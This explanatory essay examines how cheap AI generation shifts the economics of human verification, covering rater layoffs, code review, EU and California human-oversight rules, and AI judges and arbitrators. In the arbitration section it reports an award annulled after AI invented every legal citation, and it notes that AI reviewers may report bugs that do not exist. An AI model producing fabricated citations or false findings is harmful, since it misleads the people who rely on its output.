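Nine more ideas from AI are worth $31 to a company if checking an idea costs $2, but only $2 if it costs $32, because the company can rarely afford to look at them. Cheap production therefore makes checking more valuable, as people who expect to keep doing that work believe, but it also increases the reward for anyone who can do the checking without those people.

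*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) gives two reasons why better AI may not be enough in science. Anyone can still submit plausible papers written with worse systems, however reliable the best ones become. A better generator also lets one person produce many more papers, each of which must be checked separately.

The second reason is weaker when AI does the checking, because a thousand copies of a checker can read a thousand papers at once. It remains strong when a check requires running a laboratory experiment or waiting to see whether a patient recovers. The paper's proposed solution is to change what authors submit so that it is easier to check, like asking for two prime factors along with their product. This shifts some of the effort to the person who wants others to accept the work.

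### How many checkers employers need

The amount of human checking depends on how much work there is, how much of it people look at, and how long they spend on it:

hours of human checking = pieces of work × share that people check × hours per check

Suppose AI lets a company produce five times as much, and people check a fifth of the output instead of all of it. If each check takes as long as before, the hours spent checking don't change. If people get only the hard cases, and these take twice as long, the hours double. If people check only one piece in twenty, and each check still takes twice as long, the hours halve.

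This helps explain why the Swedish result may not apply to other occupations. AI doesn't increase the number of mammograms, so reducing the work needed to check each one left radiologists with less work overall. In programming and chatbots, where AI produces more output to check, human checking seems to be moving to harder cases, but the evidence is too limited to tell whether the total amount of it is growing or shrinking.

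### People who rate AI answers

Rating AI answers is about as close to pure checking as any job gets. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a newspaper's description of one rater's work at GlobalLogic, a company that supplies raters to Google. The rater sees a prompt and two answers, chooses the one that better fits the guidelines, and marks any violations. Sometimes the rater has to find a question the model fails on.

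In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 of the people who helped train its chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). The company told staff it was reducing its team of generalist "AI tutors", and announced that it would immediately increase its specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reports that xAI advertised pay of $45 to $100 an hour for tutor roles.

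At those rates, ten minutes of a tutor's time costs between $7.50 and about $17, thousands of times what Grayzel's cheapest AI grader cost per proof. An employer has little reason to pay that much for verdicts a model can supply, but good reason to pay it for a sample of human verdicts to train or test the model.

The move towards specialists continued into 2026. Bloomberg Law reported that xAI was recruiting bankers, traders and credit analysts in March to teach Grok about finance (*Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance*, 2026), but that by June it had paused hiring professionals to train Grok in specialised skills (*Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot*, 2026). A few days later, the team still included hundreds of experts, according to *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

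A pause in hiring could mean that xAI needed fewer experts, or that it had enough for now. xAI also recruits many of these experts itself, whereas its rivals typically rely on contractors from other firms. Demand for expert raters could therefore rise across the industry while xAI's own team shrinks.

The layoffs among Google's raters are harder to interpret. WIRED reported that more than 200 contract workers, most of them at GlobalLogic, lost their jobs in August 2025 (summarised in Goreja, 2025). Some feared they had trained their replacements. According to Particle's *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*, documents seen by WIRED indicated efforts to automate rating using data from human raters.

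That sounds like the codifier's curse, but the workers may have been dismissed for other reasons. Free Press Journal's *Google Lays Off Over 200 Contractors Working On Gemini And AI Overviews* reports that GlobalLogic told one worker the reason was a "ramp-down" of the project. At least two others complained to the US labour board that the company had dismissed them for organising and speaking up about working conditions. The documents are evidence that someone wanted to automate the job, but not that automation had replaced these workers.

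These news reports cover one AI developer and one contractor, so they can't show how employment or pay has changed for raters overall. They are consistent with legal benchmarks, where experts write the rubrics and a model does most of the grading.

### People who review code

In many software teams, a second programmer reads each change before it goes into the product. Martin Monperrus, who studies software engineering, argues that this can't continue when AI writes the code. A competent programmer writes a few hundred careful lines a day, few enough for a colleague to review, while a model writes as much in seconds. Monperrus expects overloaded reviewers to burn out, cut corners and end up approving everything, and concludes that AI should review the code too.

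If a small team's programmers go from producing 8 changes a day to 20 with AI, but its reviewers can handle only 10, the review queue grows by 10 a day. After 20 working days, 200 changes are waiting.

The team doesn't have to hand all its reviewing to AI, though. If AI alone reviews 12 of the 20 daily changes, people can review the other 8, which is only 40% of the changes but as much work as before. So a rising share of changes reviewed only by AI doesn't by itself show that reviewers are losing work.

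Teams can also ask for fewer changes. Monperrus treats production as practically unlimited, but the review queue depends on how many changes people want, not how many a model could write. However, if competitors accept unreviewed code without bad consequences, a careful team may find it hard to keep limiting its requests.

Another option, missing from Catalini and colleagues' four zones, is for programmers to do a task themselves because checking AI's version takes too long. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this choice. In a simplified form:

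cost of delegating = cost of using AI + cost of checking + chance of finding an error × cost of redoing the task

Suppose a task takes a programmer 10 hours. Using AI takes 1 hour, checking its work takes 3, and 30% of the time the programmer finds an error and has to do the whole task by hand. Delegating then takes 7 hours on average, so it saves time. If checking takes 7 hours instead of 3, delegating takes 11 hours on average, and the programmer is better off without AI.

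In a randomised trial cited in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, experienced programmers working on their own projects were about 19% slower with AI, largely because of the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The trial tested tools from 2025, so the figure is out of date, but the trial shows that checking can use up all the time AI saves.

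A short review queue doesn't prove that review is working. HKU's *The Verification Shift* (2026) warns that reviewers rewarded mainly for speed will tend to approve whatever they see. The number of reported bugs isn't sufficient evidence either, because an AI reviewer may report many that don't exist.

A better test is to count the serious bugs that users later find in changes approved by people, by AI or by both. The three groups of changes have to be similar in difficulty. If a company sends simple changes to AI and risky ones to people, the AI-reviewed changes will probably have fewer bugs even if AI is the worse reviewer.

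In one controlled test, OpenAI's models found more inserted bugs than paid reviewers did. In another, project maintainers rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed automatic tests. These results suggest that AI will take over the search for bugs sooner than the decision about whether a change belongs in the project. Neither study measured the effect on jobs. Even if people keep making those decisions, a team may need far fewer of them than it once needed to read every line.

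## Reasons to keep a human judge that do not rest on accuracy

Even if AI checked work better than people and for less money, people might still want a human verdict because the question is what a person wants, someone has to answer for harm, the losing side has to accept the result, or people want to stay in control of AI. These reasons support giving people the final decision more than they support paying them to check the work.

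### When the question is what someone wants

If a nurse prefers a predictable rota to a fair one, the nurse's own answer is the ground truth, so it can't be wrong in the way a grader's verdict on a proof can. A model can only predict that answer. In the food-tasting test described earlier, the best model predicted a panel's choices about as well as the typical taster did, but predicting one person's choice is a different task.

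Whether a prediction can replace asking depends on what a mistake costs. It is worth asking when:

chance of a wrong prediction × harm from acting on it > cost of asking

A model that is right 95% of the time about which film someone will enjoy is good enough, because the viewer can turn the film off. If it predicts equally well whether patients want a risky operation, it is wrong about five in every hundred. Asking all hundred would take 50 hours at half an hour each, or ten hours for each mistake avoided, and few people would call that a waste. The five are also likely to be patients whose wishes are unusual for people like them, so a hospital that stopped asking would keep failing the same kind of patient.

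Perfect prediction would prevent those mistakes, but patients would still lose something if nobody asked them what they wanted. People often work out what they want while discussing it, and a patient who never has the conversation may get the right operation without understanding the choice. Asking also gives the patient the power to refuse. If the hospital acts on its own prediction, a patient who disagrees has to persuade the hospital that the prediction is wrong.

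The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a new law under which public comments at local government meetings must come from real people. A model could probably give a council a fair summary of what residents think. But residents also comment to put pressure on the council, and a model's prediction of their views would not do that.

Some judges have begun to use AI models as a guide to how people use words. One US appeals judge asked an AI whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Supporters think this makes rulings less dependent on a judge's own choices and closer to the public's understanding of the law. Pruss and Allen call these false promises in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. Without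 a survey to check the model's answer against the public's, the judge has only a guess about what people would say.

When a decision depends on people's preferences, they have a strong claim to be asked, but nobody pays patients or voters for their answers. People are paid to explain the options, and AI can do some of that work too.

### What the law requires of a person

European data protection law has protected a human role in decisions since a 1995 directive. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced that directive in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and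 consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A lender that qualifies for one of these two exceptions can therefore let software decide every application and provide a person only for applicants who object.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in employment, education and access to essential services. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

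The article doesn't generally require anyone to review each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under the law.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late, according to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). That regulation does not amend the GDPR.

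California's new laws involve people more often. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must "corroborate" its output. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) covers SB 574, which sets rules for lawyers and for arbitrators, who settle disputes outside the courts.

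| Rule | What a person must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, article 22 | Intervene if someone contests a significant automated decision made under the contract or consent exception | Applies since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, article 14 | Be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California SB 947 | Corroborate a dismissal or disciplinary decision that rests mainly on an automated system | Signed September 2026 |
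| California SB 574, lawyers | Read and verify every citation in a court filing | Applies from January 2027 |
| California SB 574, arbitrators | Decide without delegating any part of the decision to generative AI | Applies from January 2027 |

The European rules allow software to handle most cases alone, while the Californian ones require a person to take part in each case. That person may do very little, since a manager could "corroborate" a dismissal in a minute. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the manager has an override button, but testing whether the manager would press it at the right time requires planting errors, as airports do with fake weapons in scans.

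### Paying for harm without reviewing the work

A company can be liable for AI's mistakes even if no person reviewed the output. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

An insurer could cover such losses. Suppose a company's AI writes 100,000 reports a year, and one in a thousand causes $20,000 of harm. The expected harm is $2 million a year, or $20 a report. Having people check every report at $50 each would cost $5 million, more than the harm it could prevent. The insurer might instead pay $150,000 for people to audit 3,000 reports.

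Insurers would have more trouble with mistakes that happen all at once. If a faulty update raised the error rate to one in twenty for a month, about 8,300 reports would contain roughly 400 harmful errors, costing over $8 million. A thousand engineers are unlikely to all make the same mistake on the same day. An insurer would therefore have good reason to insist on gradual updates and a quick way to switch the system off, but neither requires a person to read every report.

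Accountability can mean more than compensation. Victims may also want an explanation, or want whoever was responsible to lose their licence. The executive who chose the system and decided how to test it can answer for those decisions without having read its output. Holding a reviewer responsible when they had two minutes per report would give victims someone to blame, but it would be unfair to the reviewer and wouldn't make the next report safer.

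### The case for AI judges

Courts are a hard test for these arguments because people expect a ruling to be legitimate as well as correct. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated on OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in an international war crimes case, and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

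Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

In an April 2026 lecture, summarised by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner described another experiment, in which human judges and AI models had to determine which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

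If a judge bends a rule for a likeable defendant, an unlikeable one with the same case gets a worse result. AI could reduce that unfairness, and AI would be easier to test because researchers can give a model the same case a thousand times with only the defendant's nationality changed, which they can't do with a sitting judge. AI could also rule on small claims that people now drop because pursuing them costs too much.

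*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) makes a similar argument about criminal sentencing. Every model tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The paper treats that average as a modest benchmark, because nobody knows the correct sentence.

Closeness to the judges' average is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Suppose three judges would give the same offender two, four and nine years. The average is five, so a model that gives six years is one year away from it, while the judges are nearly three years away on average. But if the right sentence is two years, the model is wrong by four years and the judges by an average of three. The model's consistency still has some value, because a sentence shouldn't depend on which judge is free.

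### The case against them

The judges' response to sympathy may have been a strength. A Washington Post comment, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that this response shows either human fallibility or superior wisdom, and that the two may be the same. Legislators can't foresee every case, so someone has to notice when a rule produces a result that nobody wanted.

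In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi objects even to a model that perfectly predicted a good judge's rulings, because it would reach those rulings through correlations in legal texts, and a valid ruling has to rest on legal reasons. Posner likewise doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision.

But Posner also thinks there is a gap between how human judges justify their decisions and how they make them. Human and AI judges may therefore both give reasons that aren't the real ones. With a model, researchers can at least change the fact given as the reason for its ruling and see whether the ruling changes.

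A more serious problem is that many courts might use the same model. When human judges disagree, their rulings give higher courts competing arguments to choose between. A single model could repeat the same mistake in every court that used it, with no disagreement to draw attention to it. Whoever trained the model would also have great influence over the law.

Litigants could also practise on an AI judge. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, has a tool that predicts a dispute's outcome from one side's submission. The tool uses the same analytical reasoning as the association's AI arbitrator. A party that could run it repeatedly might keep rewording its claim until the tool predicted a win, which is the same selection problem that affects other AI judges.

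For close cases, Posner wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Accuracy can't settle such cases, so it matters more who has the authority to decide. But this argument applies to a small share of cases, and gives little reason for a person to decide a routine claim over an unpaid invoice.

### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

In arbitration, the parties agree to accept a private ruling instead of going to court. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes how its tool handles a case:

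1. The parties submit their claims and evidence, and confirm that the AI has summarised them correctly.
2. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts a ruling.
3. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award.

The human arbitrator is responsible for the award. But the parties don't see the AI's draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator changed anything.

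The AAA launched the tool in November 2025 for construction disputes that arbitrators decide from documents alone. The limit is $25,000, according to the National Law Review. Quinn Emanuel reported that the tool made cases 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper in early testing but had not issued an award as of March 2026. The AAA's chief executive had described a flood of requests, as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). One reason there were still no awards is that both sides have to agree to use the tool.

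A human signature may not satisfy California's new law, SB 574. The Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that it would make the tool "virtually unusable" in California, because arbitrators may not delegate "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI. An AI that drafts the ruling probably does not comply. The AAA opposed the bill unless it was amended, but legislators kept the ban on delegation and passed the bill with no votes against it, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026).

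In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled a sole arbitrator's award over his use of AI, finding that AI had invented every legal citation in the ruling (Mayer Brown, *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, 2026). The court held that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, 2026).

The objection was to the delegation itself, which came to light through mistakes. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect overreliance on AI without such obvious signs. As models make fewer mistakes, a ban on delegation will become harder to enforce, even if the reason for it remains just as strong.

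US federal law leaves open whether two parties could agree to let AI decide their dispute without a human arbitrator. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor Amy Schmitz says the 1925 arbitration law tells courts to enforce agreements according to their terms, but she doubts that courts would enforce an award that no person had signed. Consent is a good reason to respect an AI ruling when two construction companies knowingly choose one, but a much weaker reason when a customer or employee has accepted a standard contract without a real choice. The AAA expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes.

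### Whether people accept AI decisions

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which ordinary people thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer than those before an AI. The difference shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that were easier to interpret. The belief that humans would be more accurate and thorough seemed to explain more of the difference than doubts about whether AI could understand the people involved.

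So part of the preference for human judges depends on accuracy and may fade if AI proves more accurate. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. Experience may have increased their trust, but people who already trusted AI were also more likely to start using it. Neither study shows how someone would feel after losing a home or a job because of an AI's ruling.

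### Keeping control

Some people want human oversight for reasons that go beyond any single decision. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that giving AI legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*.

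A month later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, proposed an international "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

One objection is that human oversight does little good if the overseer can't assess the work. An official who doesn't understand a plan can veto it but can't tell whether to do so. Under the AI Act, overseers are supposed to remain aware of automation bias, but flawed advice misled even the physicians with AI training in the Pakistani trial.

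People can control some things without that expertise. A passenger who can't drive still controls a taxi by choosing the destination, noticing when it goes the wrong way and getting out. This works when mistakes are visible and there is time to correct them. It works badly for the decisions on the Pope's list, since nobody can reverse a death or stop a missile after it has hit.

For those decisions, people have to exercise control earlier, by deciding which targets are forbidden or what evidence an arrest requires. A commander with ten seconds to approve each strike adds little to such rules. Independent AI checkers could help people see whether a system follows the rules, provided the checkers don't make the same mistakes it does.

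Human control would still matter if AI made no mistakes. An AI that applied today's sentencing law perfectly would keep applying it after the public came to think it cruel, unless people could change the law. To do that, they need a vote and a legislature whose decisions the AI has to follow, but they don't need a person to review every sentence.

### A right to a human decision is not a job

How much paid work these reasons protect depends on how a court or company gives people their say. Suppose an arbitration service handles 1,000 small disputes a year, and each takes a person five hours to decide.

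| Arrangement | Human hours |
|---|---:|
| A person decides every dispute | 5,000 |
| AI drafts every ruling and a person reviews each for one hour | 1,000 |
| AI decides, and a person spends five hours on each appeal, with 5% appealing | 250 |
| The same, with 50% appealing | 2,500 |

In the third row, everyone has a right to a human decision, but the service needs only a twentieth of the hours. The AAA thinks its tool could create more opportunities for arbitrators by increasing the number of cases. With one-hour reviews, the service in the example would need five times as many disputes to keep its arbitrators as busy as before.

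A law can require people to keep spending time on checking. California's citation rule requires a lawyer to read every case cited in a court filing, however good the software is. But the rule is mainly meant to keep invented or misquoted cases out of court, so it will be harder to defend once software checks citations more reliably than lawyers do.

Appeals may also become more common if AI can write them for almost nothing. Carolino reports that Robert Buckland, a former UK lord chancellor, has urged judges to use costs orders to limit "AI slop" from people who represent themselves. Such orders would reduce hopeless appeals but also deter people with good cases and little money. A court could instead have AI reject hopeless appeals, but the people whose appeals were rejected would never reach a human judge.
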